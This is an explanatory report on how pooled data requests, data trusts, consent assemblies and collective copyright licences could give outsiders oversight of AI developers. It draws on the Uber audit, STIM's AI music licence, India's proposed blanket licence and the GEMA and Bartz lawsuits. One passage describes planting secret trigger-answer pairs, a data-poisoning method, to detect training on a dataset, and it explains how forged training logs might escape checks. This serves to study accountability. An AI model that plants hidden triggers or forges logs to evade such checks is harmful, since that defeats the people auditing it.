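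Another proposed change would have made it easier for Uber to argue in the deactivation case that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers. At present, if a human could have made a decision equally well, that may count against a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, this would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit as a result.

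These are legal predictions, and the choice of cases affects them. All four cases had ended well for the workers or the regulator, so tightening the law could only make the results look worse. A test that included weak or vexatious requests might have found some benefits from tightening it. The drivers might also have won under the new wording, since people who ask how an algorithm uses their data to rate them are pursuing a data protection purpose, even if they also want better pay. In the deactivation case, the failure to hear the drivers would still have mattered. The study is more convincing about delay and cost than about who would have won.

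The member states have moved away from parts of the Commission's text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the rules on automated decisions. However, the Council kept a version of the limits on access requests in its October position. Workers' organisations will have to watch whether the final law lets a company conclude that a request is abusive from its purpose alone.

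### Could pooled requests reveal how a model was trained?

The Uber audit worked because the company keeps records for each driver that include the algorithm's decisions. Many other deployed systems also keep records of their decisions about each person. For example, rejected and successful job applicants could each request their score from a hiring tool and pool the results to compare age groups, even where the law doesn't require such a comparison.

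Volunteer bias could badly mislead people who pool their data. A tool might pass 20% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones. If younger people volunteer at the same rate whatever their result, their sample will show a pass rate of 20%. If older people are twice as likely to volunteer after a rejection, only about 11% of their sample will have passed. Dividing the older group's pass rate by the younger group's would give an impact ratio of 0.56, which would suggest serious discrimination even though the tool passes both groups at the same rate. Organisers would need to recruit people before they learned their results, or obtain the overall pass rates from the company to correct the sample.

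Training data are harder to investigate, because a developer may be unable to find one person's data among scraped web pages. Pooling requests can partly solve this problem. Suppose a developer trained on posts from a patients' forum, and its search finds a given member's posts only 10% of the time. A single request would probably find nothing. If 50 members asked, there would be about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) that at least one would receive a positive answer, which would show that the developer had used the forum.

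The calculation assumes that each search fails independently. If the developer never searches the relevant part of its dataset, all 50 requests will fail for the same reason. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the Council's position includes new rules on pseudonymisation intended to make AI training easier. These rules could add another obstacle, because a developer that has replaced names with codes may find it harder to match a request to a record.

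Even a successful campaign of this kind would reveal only some of the sources. It would not show how the developer filtered the data, what the model learned or which safety tests it failed. Drivers could compare Uber's payments because each payment was a separate decision about a particular person. A training run produces one model from everyone's data, so the training records contain no individual outcomes to compare.

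People can also pool objections and lawsuits, though the Cologne court refused to stop Meta's training when a consumer association asked. Bulk requests could be expensive for a developer to answer, though they would cost very little if it automated its replies. Under the Commission's proposal, requests sent mainly to cause expense would also be among the easiest to refuse.

Pooling conversations with chatbots is more promising. A developer usually stores them by account, so thousands of users could request their histories and give copies to researchers. The researchers could compare how the model answers people of different ages or in different languages, and check whether its behaviour changed after an update. Such a study would examine the deployed product rather than its training, but it would use records of real use that outside testers rarely see. The volunteers would have to trust whoever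 held the data, since a chat history can reveal far more about a person than a list of taxi trips and may contain other people's secrets.

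## What would a data trust add?

People who pool their pay records or chat histories must rely on the good faith of whoever collects them. A data trust would add a duty of loyalty to the contributors, and a court could intervene if the trustees put anyone else's interests first. The trustees would also stay in place after a campaign ended, so they could keep bargaining with companies for years.

Existing proposals differ greatly in scale. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence propose many competing trusts that use the rights their members already have. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar propose one national trust that supplies training data to commercial developers and sets conditions on its use.

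### Placing rights in trust

In an ordinary trust, one person manages an asset, such as land or money, for someone else's benefit. English courts developed trusts in the Middle Ages to help people such as crusaders, who had put their land in another person's name while they were away and had no remedy under the common law if that person refused to give it back.

In Delacroix and Lawrence's design, the members usually both create the trust and benefit from it. They place their rights over personal data in the trust, but the data itself can stay where it is already stored. A trust might run its own servers, or it might leave storage to a specialist and only decide who may use the data.

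Suppose Marta and 200,000 other nurses join a trust whose terms allow AI developers to train on members' posts only if an independent auditor may test the model's medical advice. The trustees send access requests to find out which developers hold the posts. If a developer refuses the audit, the trustees object on every member's behalf to its training on the posts and demand erasure where the law allows it. A developer that accepts gets permission to use well-organised data, including discussions from closed forums that it could not scrape. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine a similar arrangement for social media, in which users would tell a platform which trust they belong to and the trust would negotiate the terms.

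### The duty of loyalty

A trustee's duty is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Trustees must act solely in the members' interests. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally, prudently and impartially. They may receive a salary but may not profit from the trust.

For this reason, Delacroix and Lawrence reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat companies that collect data as "information fiduciaries". Such a company also has to make money from the data for its shareholders, so it is like a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs they prescribe. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not be the trustee of its own training data.

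Trustees who are loyal to a trust's members may not serve the public, however. If the trust's terms put income first, its trustees would have to take a better-paid deal over one that included an audit. They would also owe nothing to someone like Ben, whom the police detained because of another man's tattoo, unless the terms made such people beneficiaries. Trust law allows this. In one of Delacroix and Lawrence's examples, a person places their genetic data in trust for their children or other relatives.

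### Many trusts or one?

Delacroix and Lawrence want a choice of trusts because people disagree about risk. One trust might favour medical research, another income and a third privacy. Members could switch trusts, so trustees who ignored them would lose influence.

But a choice of trusts also divides bargaining power. On the figures in the earlier bargaining example, a strict trust that withheld 10% of a developer's records would cost the developer about $11 million a year, whereas a single trust that withheld 90% would cost it $260 million. Several trusts could agree on common terms, but the developer could offer one of them a better price to abandon the agreement.

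A trust also has to attract members. Many people do not know how much data companies collect about them, and Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts might mainly help the already well informed. They consider enrolling everyone in publicly funded default trusts, much as some countries enrol workers in pensions, with reminders that members can leave or switch, but they urge great caution because this would be paternalistic. A default trust could almost immediately become large enough to bargain, but its trustees would speak for many people who had never chosen them.

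Someone would also have to pay for the trustees and their liability insurance. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors.

### Using GDPR rights against a developer

Some of the rights that trustees would exercise work poorly against AI developers. The right to data portability, for example, lets people obtain their data in a machine-readable form and move it elsewhere. It covers only data that the person provided and that the company processes on the basis of consent or a contract, so it does not cover training data that a developer processes on the basis of legitimate interests.

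The trustees could still use portability to build their own collection of all the members' posts on the forum where Marta has an account, but the forum would keep its copy and might sell it to a developer. To offer exclusive access to the posts, the trustees would also have to stop the forum from selling them.

The right of access covers more data, but companies have a month to reply and can choose the format. Delacroix and Lawrence want computers to answer trusts' requests within milliseconds. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, companies might refuse such requests on the ground that the trustees wanted the data for bargaining. Trustees' objections and demands for erasure would face the same limits as Marta's.

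None of these rights entitles anyone to inspect a model or read the results of its safety tests, so the trustees would have to bargain for that access. Delacroix and Lawrence have fairly modest expectations in the similar case of credit agencies, which also rely on legitimate interests and can usually refuse erasure. They expect trustees to press for more openness and for a say in the terms on which the agencies share data.

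### Can people hand over their rights?

In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, commissioned a legal report, which concluded that data cannot form the basis of a trust because they are not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights, not things. When a trustee holds a bank balance, for example, the asset is only a right to receive payment from the bank. Some rights are too personal to be held in trust, and a Canadian court found this of a licence to practise dentistry because it was so closely tied to the dentist. Delacroix and Lawrence see no obvious public policy reason to exclude data rights in the same way.

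It is harder to show that trustees may exercise GDPR rights for other people. Because Article 80 covers only complaints and lawsuits, Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that people could not yet mandate a trustee to exercise their rights of access, erasure and portability, and that legislators would have to intervene. Delacroix and Lawrence thought a national law allowing this would probably be compatible with EU law, since it would not necessarily add to companies' duties.

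A trust could partly get round the problem by acting as each member's authorised representative, as Worker Info Exchange did for Uber drivers. But members can withdraw that authority at any time. If the nurses' trust promised a developer five years of data, each nurse could still withdraw her own data before the five years were up.

If people transferred their rights outright to the trust, its promises and threats would be more credible, but Marta could no longer object to a deal she disliked. The recitals of the EU's Data Governance Act describe GDPR rights as personal rights that people cannot waive. Keeping these rights with individuals protects dissenters but weakens the trustees' bargaining position.

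### A national trust for training data

Chan and colleagues propose a public trust in a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States or Britain. Its board would represent a wide range of society and report to the legislature.

The trust would first gather data. It would scrape the web continuously, perhaps starting from the Common Crawl archive, and document what it collected. Users of sites that forbid scraping could choose to contribute their data, as could crowdworkers, whom developers pay to write examples or rank a model's answers. The trust would also seek the user data that companies such as Google and Meta hold, by asking users to transfer it or through a government mandate. Chan and colleagues accept that a mandate may look radical, but think public control would be far better than private control without accountability.

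The trust would then license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue and could attach other conditions. It might require regular internal and external audits, or limits on how many queries each customer can send, which would make it harder to flood the web with poor material. The audits that Chan and colleagues describe would check the quality of a model's output and the filters meant to catch bad content. They are narrower than audits of a developer's safety practices, but the design would allow the trust to ask for broader ones.

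### Checking what a developer trained on

A licence gives the trust little leverage if developers can secretly add their own data. Chan and colleagues think a complete ban on scraping is infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists also scrape. They propose technical checks on developers that have agreed to use only the trust's data.

A trust could check whether a model was trained on its dataset by hiding secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data. A model trained on the data should give the secret answer when the trust enters the matching input, and other models should almost never give it. The method is based on data poisoning, where changing just 0.01% of a set of captioned images can plant a chosen response. However, a developer that trained on both the trust's data and its own could still pass this check.

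To detect such additions, the trust would require the developer to save copies of the model during training and log which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust would test whether the initial weights were random, then repeat parts of the training to see whether it reached nearly the same weights.

Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original training, so the trust would have to check a sample. Suppose the log has 1,000 intervals and the developer used private data in ten of them. If the trust repeats 5% of the intervals at random, it has about a 40% chance of checking at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95^10). If it repeats 20%, the chance rises to about 89%, but the trust needs a fifth of the original run's computing power. It could save money by checking the intervals in which the weights changed most. Even so, Chan and colleagues knew of no method with a formal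 guarantee against forged logs.

The trust must also confirm that the developer releases the same model the trust checked. A cloud company could check the developer's model against a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and refuse to run it if they don't match. If the developer has its own data centre, the trust could compare the released model's answers with those of the approved copy. Chan and colleagues concede that little can be done if nobody outside the developer has the final weights.

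These checks would reveal more than the audits in the licence. The trust, or a contractor bound by confidentiality, would see the model's weights at many stages of training and already know what was in the dataset. An auditor could use the same material to study when a model acquired a dangerous ability. Developers would probably resist for that reason and to protect their trade secrets.

### Would developers have to deal with the trust?

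Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to get developers to join. The trust could offer cleaner data, lower legal risk and a label similar to Fair Trade. The label would work only if enough customers cared about it to cover the cost of compliance. Governments could also require companies to get the trust's authorisation before training commercial models on scraped data.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues thought the political will for such a trust might already exist, because ChatGPT and artists' lawsuits had drawn attention to AI. But the Council of the EU has since supported Article 88bis, the proposed GDPR provision on AI training, and a company with a secure right to scrape has less reason to accept a trust's conditions.

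Delay also weakens the plan. Chan and colleagues advised governments to act early, before developers could replace human writing with synthetic data. Developers have since collected far more of the web, and a new trust could not take back their copies. Unless a law also covered that older material, the trust would control only new text and whatever data companies had never been able to scrape.

If a law required developers to get permission to train, the trust's leverage would come from the state's power to punish them. They would have to negotiate even if they already had all the data they wanted. A legislature willing to pass such a law could also require audits directly. The trust would still be useful for adjusting conditions to particular models and collecting revenue, but it would no longer be essential for oversight.

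Foreign developers are harder to oversee. They could scrape the same pages and train abroad, where the trust might be unable to check their logs. A government could keep their products out of its market, but it could not easily stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public. Chan and colleagues accepted that the trust could not track every small team. They gave open-source developers lower priority because they expected those developers to remain behind the leading companies.

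AI companies might lobby or corrupt the trust's board, and a government might press the trust to release private data to the intelligence services. Chan and colleagues recommend independence similar to a central bank's, strict rules on conflicts of interest and funding from the trust's own royalties. Royalties would reduce the government's hold over the trust, but they would create another conflict of interest, because a trust funded by a share of developers' revenue loses money whenever it refuses a licence over a failed audit.

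### What trusts have achieved so far

No data trust is publicly known to have won audit access from an AI developer. In 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no initiative to create a trust for training data, and no country appears to have set up the trust they proposed since then.

Most data trust pilots had aims other than overseeing AI developers. In 2019 the Open Data Institute and its partners explored whether trusts could help organisations share data on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in London. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, later supported pilots involving family doctors' records, a study of Scottish children and the English town of Brixham. These projects could test how to recruit members or share data responsibly, but not whether a trust could make an AI developer open its systems.

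The best-known failure was in Toronto. In 2017 a public agency, Waterfront Toronto, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district full of sensors. Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent body, later called the Urban Data Trust, to approve the collection and use of data from public spaces. It was not a trust in the strict legal sense, and Sidewalk Labs, which wanted to build the district, had designed the body that would oversee its data. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser in 2018 because the proposal did not require other companies to remove identifying details when they collected data.

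In October 2019 Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the Urban Data Trust and leave oversight to public bodies and existing law. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The trust never operated, so the case offers little evidence of how well one would work. It does suggest that people will doubt a trust's independence if the company it oversees writes its rules.

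UK Biobank is a more encouraging precedent, although it is a charity rather than a members' trust of the kind Delacroix and Lawrence propose. It holds health data from about 500,000 volunteers and requires approved researchers to follow its conditions, which it can do because nobody can scrape the records from the web.

### The EU's registered intermediaries

The EU has tried to encourage a broader group of organisations, called data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with those who want to use it. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires these intermediaries to register.

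An intermediary may charge for its services, but it may not sell the data or use them to develop its own products. It must also keep its intermediation business legally separate from its other services. When it helps people exercise their data rights, it must act in their best interest. These rules resemble a trustee's duties in some respects. But an intermediary can also serve two companies that exchange data, and the act describes it as a neutral third party, whereas the nurses' trustees would not be neutral in a negotiation with a developer.

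The European Commission's register listed 33 intermediaries in May 2026, up from 24 in July 2025. They were in eight countries, so most member states had none. France had 12 and the Netherlands had ten. Two of the French names include the word "DataTrust", but registration does not show that an organisation is a legal trust, and it does not oblige any AI developer to deal with that organisation.

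The Commission wants to make the system voluntary. Its Digital Omnibus proposal would move the rules on intermediaries into another law, the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. A Commission summary that Cámara de España (2026) republished lists voluntary "trust-marks" among the benefits for smaller companies. An intermediary could then presumably operate without having the label or meeting its conditions.

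Supporters and critics of the change disagree about what holds intermediaries back. A compromise text from the Council of the EU cites an evaluation that found the rules "overly stringent" and the definition of an intermediary weak. Strict rules might deter companies, since an intermediary that cannot profit from the data has to rely on fees or public money. A weak definition might also leave some businesses unsure whether they need to register, so the register could understate the number of intermediaries.

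EDRi (2026) objects that simplification "cannot be used to disguise a shift in power" and calls for clear, enforceable definitions of terms such as "trusted" data services. Berjon argues more generally, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, that people and businesses are more willing to take part in a market when protections are dependable and enforcement is predictable. If so, looser rules could make people less willing to hand their data to an intermediary.

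Late enforcement may explain part of the low figure. The Dutch competition authority became responsible for the act only in November 2024, according to ACM's *Data Governance Act*, and approved its first intermediary after that. All ten Dutch registrations therefore came within about 18 months. The strict rules did not stop those organisations, though they may have discouraged others. If the main problem is that few people want an intermediary, a voluntary label will not solve it.

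The outcome is still open, since the European Parliament's joint draft report of June 2026 also contained new rules on intermediaries, as MLex reported.

### Who would speak for the members?

Trustees with a duty of loyalty still need to know what their members want. Delacroix and Lawrence would let a trust's terms require regular consultation, so that the trust worked much like a cooperative. That suits a trust whose members take an interest in it, but a national or default trust would represent millions of people who might never attend a meeting.

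*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", which resemble juries for decisions about data. A data protection regulator might invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then select 30 to 200 of the volunteers so that the group reflects the population. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss a proposed use of data, and accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions. The assembly would issue a recommendation only if at least 75% of its members agreed.

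Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to buy pictures from online platforms to train an image generator. Because the platforms cannot trace everyone who appears in the pictures, the assembly includes people who never used the platforms. The regulator holds an additional assembly for women and racialised people because AI systems have harmed these groups before. The main assembly refuses because users could not have foreseen this use when they uploaded their pictures. In another invented case, an assembly lets websites use data to improve their design but not to run advertising experiments. An assembly could similarly make its approval conditional on an independent audit.

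Selecting non-users would give people like Ben a voice they would lack in a trust run only for those who supplied the data. But Kyi and colleagues have not tested the proposal with real participants. They cite research on ordinary citizens' assemblies, in which 90% of proposed policies won more than 70% support. That makes a 75% threshold look achievable, although those assemblies were not deciding whether a company could have people's data.

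An assembly's decisions would also need legal force. A developer that relies on legitimate interests does not need consent, so it could ignore an assembly's refusal. Kyi and colleagues suggest turning assemblies' decisions into codes of conduct under the GDPR, or eventually creating a new legal ground based on them. The new ground could let a company use the data of people who disagreed with the assembly, so those people would still need a right to object.

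Combining the two ideas could solve part of the problem. An assembly could decide which conditions the public wants, and trustees could write them into licences and enforce them in court. This would work only if developers needed the trust's data or its authorisation.

The voting rule would also matter. If 60% of an assembly wanted to refuse and 40% wanted to accept, neither side would reach 75%, and the result would depend on whether the company could proceed without a decision. Kyi and colleagues would also let a company return with a revised proposal to a new assembly. Suppose 70% of the public supports a proposal and discussion changes nobody's mind. A random assembly of 100 people would have about a 16% chance of reaching 75% support, but the chance that at least one of five assemblies would approve is almost 60%. Trustees could prevent this by requiring a substantial change to the proposal,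 or a long wait, before a company asked again.

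## Can collective licences require transparency and audits?

A data trust would have to recruit members and settle its legal status before it could bargain with an AI developer. Collecting societies, which license copyright works for many creators, did both long ago, and a few now sell licences for AI training. A licensee usually has to report what it used so that the society can share out the money. A collective licence can therefore give outsiders a contractual right to some of a developer's records.

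Few AI developers have accepted a collective licence. The largest have preferred private deals with individual publishers, or have trained on copyright works without permission and defended themselves in court. So far, the court cases have revealed more about training than the licences have.

### How a collecting society works

A songwriter who joins a society lets it license certain uses of their songs. A radio station buys one licence for everything the society represents and reports what it plays. The society matches the reports against its database, deducts its costs and pays its members. It also pays societies abroad for foreign songs, under agreements in which the societies represent each other's members.

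A collective licence saves both sides a huge number of negotiations. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a committee's working paper on AI training published by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), suggests that the material on the internet may have a billion copyright owners. If each agreement cost only $5 to negotiate, a developer would spend $5 billion before paying any royalties.

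A voluntary collective licence covers only the works of people who have joined the collecting society. An extended collective licence also covers non-members' works. The law allows this if the society represents a large part of a profession, but the society must pay non-members on equal terms and let them opt out. Under a compulsory, or statutory, licence, rightsholders cannot refuse, and a public body or a court sets the price.

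| Licence | Who may refuse | Who writes the inspection terms |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Creators, the society and the developer | The society and the developer |
| Extended | The same parties, and non-members can opt out | The society and the developer, sometimes under public supervision |
| Compulsory | No rightsholder | The legislature or the government |

A collecting society that can refuse to grant a licence has some leverage, because it can make inspection a condition of the licence, but the developer can also turn the licence down. A compulsory licence removes the rightsholders' leverage, but a legislature could include an inspection right that binds every developer using the works. Whether a compulsory licence helps or harms oversight therefore depends mostly on the terms the legislature sets.

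Governments disagree about which form of licensing suits AI. The Indian committee feared that if societies could refuse to license, they would demand very high royalties that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford. The US Copyright Office preferred voluntary licensing, with extended licences as a fallback. According to DPIIT, the Office warned that government-set royalty rates under a compulsory licence are difficult to undo.

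### What a royalty can reveal

A collecting society cannot check a payment without seeing the records behind it. A 2014 EU directive therefore requires licensees to share whatever information they hold that societies need to collect and distribute royalties. Many licences also let the society send an accountant to inspect the licensee's books. How much an inspection would reveal about an AI system depends on how royalties are calculated under the licence.

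| Basis of the royalty | Records needed to check it | What they reveal about the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly fee | None | Nothing |
| Share of revenue | Accounts | What the product earns |
| Share of revenue, divided by type of work | Accounts and a breakdown of the training data | The rough make-up of the dataset |
| Each work's influence on the output | Accounts, outputs and an analysis linking them to the training data | Which works shaped which outputs, if the analysis is reliable |

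Suppose a music generator earns €10 million and owes 10% of it, or €1 million, to songwriters. If the company hides €2 million of revenue, the songwriters lose €200,000, and an accountant could discover this without seeing the model. Now suppose the analysis credits a song with 1% of the total influence when the true figure is 2%. Its writer loses €10,000, which goes to other writers, and the company's bill does not change. The company therefore has little reason to care whether the analysis is accurate, so pressure to examine the model itself is more likely to come from the writers.

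### Sweden's licence for AI music

In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM, which represents about 100,000 artists, announced a licence for companies that generate music with AI. Desmarais (2025) reported that STIM called its agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, the first of its kind in the world. Members choose whether to make their music available.

The licence bases payment on how much existing works influenced the generated music. According to STIM's *License for AI services*, the company must use an attribution provider approved by the licensor. The provider analyses the generated music to estimate which recordings and compositions influenced it and by how much, and the company passes the results to STIM. *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, names Sureel as the preferred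 provider and describes the resulting revenues as "auditable in real time".

STIM gains more leverage by requiring a new licence whenever a company wants to retrain its model or train it further. It can renegotiate with each new version, whereas a society that sold a permanent licence would be bound by the terms it first accepted. Licensees must also make sure that the output is labelled as AI-generated.

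STIM enforces all this as a party to the contract. It can inspect the attribution reports and the payments, but its public summary of the terms does not mention the model's weights or safety tests.

The attribution reports are also hard to verify. The most direct way to measure a song's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for every song in a catalogue of 10,000 would take 10,000 extra training runs, so practical tools have to estimate. DPIIT rejected royalties based on each work's value to the model, quoting American legal scholars who found no attribution technique "shown to work with complex Generative AI models". STIM's approach is more likely to work with a small model trained on a known catalogue than with a chatbot trained on much of the web. Even so, a songwriter who doubts the result needs someone other than Sureel to test it, because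 Sureel has a commercial interest in its own method.

The scheme is still very small. Music Business Worldwide reported that STIM started with two start-ups and "a deliberately limited repertoire" to test the framework in a controlled setting. No large AI developer appears to have signed. The biggest rights owners can also bypass collective licensing. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* describes the separate agreements that Universal Music Group made with the two companies in October 2025. The Udio agreement also settled a lawsuit. Universal has enough famous recordings to bargain alone. When companies like it stay out, a society has less music to withhold when it bargains for everyone else.

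### India's proposed blanket licence

The Indian working paper of December 2025 proposes a compulsory licence for every kind of copyright work. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called the proposal probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government to pay rightsholders for AI training.

Under the plan, a developer could train on any work it had lawful access to, and rightsholders could not refuse. It would still have to pay for a subscription to train on a newspaper's paywalled articles. Once its product earned money, the developer would owe a percentage of its worldwide revenue each year. This would also apply to products trained before the law changed. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years, and courts could overturn it. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT),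 would collect the money.

Each developer would have to send CRCAT a form describing the categories of data it trained on (such as text or music), the type of source (such as social media or online libraries), and the nature of the material (such as news or literature). CRCAT would use the form to divide the royalties among types of work. DPIIT wants a "light touch" format, partly modelled on the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires.

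The committee's reasons for the compulsory licence also explain why the form requires so little information. It considered letting rightsholders opt out of training, but concluded that they could not enforce an opt-out unless developers disclosed all their training data in detail. It thought such disclosure would be too burdensome and might expose trade secrets. Under a compulsory licence, rightsholders cannot refuse, so developers never have to prove that they left a work out. This removes one of the public's best arguments for detailed disclosure.

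Enforcing the requirement of lawful access would still require some detail. If a form lists "online libraries" as a source, a novelist can't tell whether the developer bought her book or downloaded a pirated copy. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, written at an Indian law school, objects that the proposal does not make clear how much developers must disclose, how anyone would detect a false form or what would happen to a developer that submitted one. It asks whether courts could order developers to hand over evidence, or whether independent auditors would check the forms.

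Developers might have to reveal more in court than on the form. Vajiram & Ravi's *One Nation One Licence*, a summary by an exam-preparation company, says that courts would presume a rightsholder's claim to be valid and require the developer to disprove misuse or non-payment. To win, a developer might have to produce detailed records of how it trained its model. But only people who could afford to sue would benefit, and the court might keep the records confidential.

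The payments could be too small to give most creators a reason to check anything. The working paper proposes no rate, but cites an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe $200 million. Split equally among 50 million registered works, that would be $4 per work. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation expects the money to be divided among so many people that each share would be insignificant. CRCAT's member societies would have more at stake, since a larger share for music would leave less for books, and they might press for audits of the breakdown between types of work.

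Developers might also avoid the licence by training abroad. Indian copyright law applies only to copying within India, so the centre argues that a company could train its model on foreign servers and then sell the product to Indian customers. India could try to prevent this by making payment and disclosure conditions of selling AI products in the country, though that would be closer to market regulation than to a copyright licence.

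Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted a free exception for AI training instead of the committee's plan, and the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented from the committee's recommendation. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) argues for an opt-out for publicly accessible material and commercial licences for proprietary datasets. The information technology ministry supported the plan but wanted to exempt developers below a minimum revenue.

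The proposal has since stalled. The government extended the consultation to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). The committee had promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI outputs, for the same month. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had not yet prepared it. So there is not yet a licence for developers to comply with or a form for anyone to inspect.

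The Delhi High Court has begun to consider whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and the court's order was the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, called the order a narrow escape for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) emphasises that it is only interim. If the final judgment also favours OpenAI, developers will have a stronger case against paying for what they are already allowed to do for free.

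### Licences for Māori and African-language data

Some communities want control over data more than they want royalties. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands, languages and cultures. Copyright is poorly suited to this, because it usually belongs to individual authors or companies and eventually expires. A language has no author, and the people who speak it may want to protect it indefinitely. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance was responding to an open-data movement that focused on making data easy to share and paid less attention to who would benefit.

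Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has turned this principle into a licence. In 2018 it asked volunteers to record themselves reading Māori sentences, and it used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. Some 2,500 people provided over 300 hours of speech in ten days. Kukutai (2024) reports that the Māori language is legally recognised as a *taonga*, or treasure, belonging to the Māori people, and that Te Hiku wrote stewardship licences for its apps and for the speech-processing service behind one of them.

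The broadcaster Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) *License* prohibits anyone from using its Kaituhi tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, also binds Te Hiku Media, which is the guardian of whatever users share and promises to use it only in keeping with Māori values and customs and to revitalise the language. Te Hiku Media describes the licence as a work in progress.

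Te Hiku would have to enforce these terms itself, probably by suing for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Restrictions on use are harder to monitor than royalties, because a company breaking the terms sends no usage reports. Te Hiku could plant secret test phrases in its data, as a public data trust might, but otherwise it would depend on whistleblowers or court-ordered disclosure.

A licence also has no effect on recordings that a developer can get elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including, by OpenAI's count, 1,381 hours of Māori. Members of Te Hiku's team objected that OpenAI had taken Indigenous languages without permission, but they could not tell from the published information whose recordings it had used. Te Hiku's carefully transcribed recordings probably remained valuable, because automatic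 labels on web audio can be wrong, but a developer could build a Māori speech model without them.

Lawyers at the University of Pretoria and at Strathmore University in Nairobi designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African-language datasets. An ordinary open licence gives a student in Lagos and a large American company the same free access, although the company can profit far more. The Nwulite Obodo licence is meant to prevent this unfairness. Users in Africa and other developing countries get broadly open terms, while users elsewhere have to agree to share benefits, which can include money or help for the community that supplied the data.

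The dataset's publisher has to negotiate and enforce the second tier. It could negotiate a right to inspect the model, but sharing benefits does not require one. A small university group would struggle to notice that a company had downloaded its dataset through an African subsidiary or trained on somebody else's copy. No large developer has announced that it accepted either the Kaitiakitanga licence or the second tier of the African one.

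### What lawsuits have revealed

Rightsholders can sometimes force a developer to disclose information without a licence agreement. Since 2024, GEMA, the German collecting society for music, has offered AI companies a licence for 30% of their net income. OpenAI did not take one, and GEMA sued it over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs.

GEMA based its case largely on answers anyone could get from ChatGPT, which reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court compared these answers with the originals and decided that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both the memorised copies and ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. The court held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts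 of material, did not cover memorised copies.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, held it liable for damages and required it to give GEMA information. German courts order such disclosure mainly to let claimants calculate what they are owed, so the information concerns the songs in dispute and goes to GEMA rather than the public. OpenAI could still appeal, and other courts may disagree about memorisation. A week earlier, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

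The method also favours famous works, because models are more likely to memorise lyrics that appear on many websites. A little-known songwriter may be unable to extract a single line, even if a developer trained on all their lyrics. The songwriter would need to see the training data to prove that their work was used.

Authors did obtain evidence from inside a developer in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three writers filed in California in 2024 against the company behind the Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup described in a ruling how Anthropic had built its library. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from sites such as Library Genesis, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Court papers unsealed in early 2026 added internal discussions about the scanning, including a planning document showing that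 Anthropic wanted to keep the project quiet. Anthropic had not volunteered these facts in any account of its training data.

Much of the technical evidence remained sealed, including which collections went into the data mixes for particular models. Courts often allow this to protect trade secrets. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine material that other authors, researchers and safety auditors could not.

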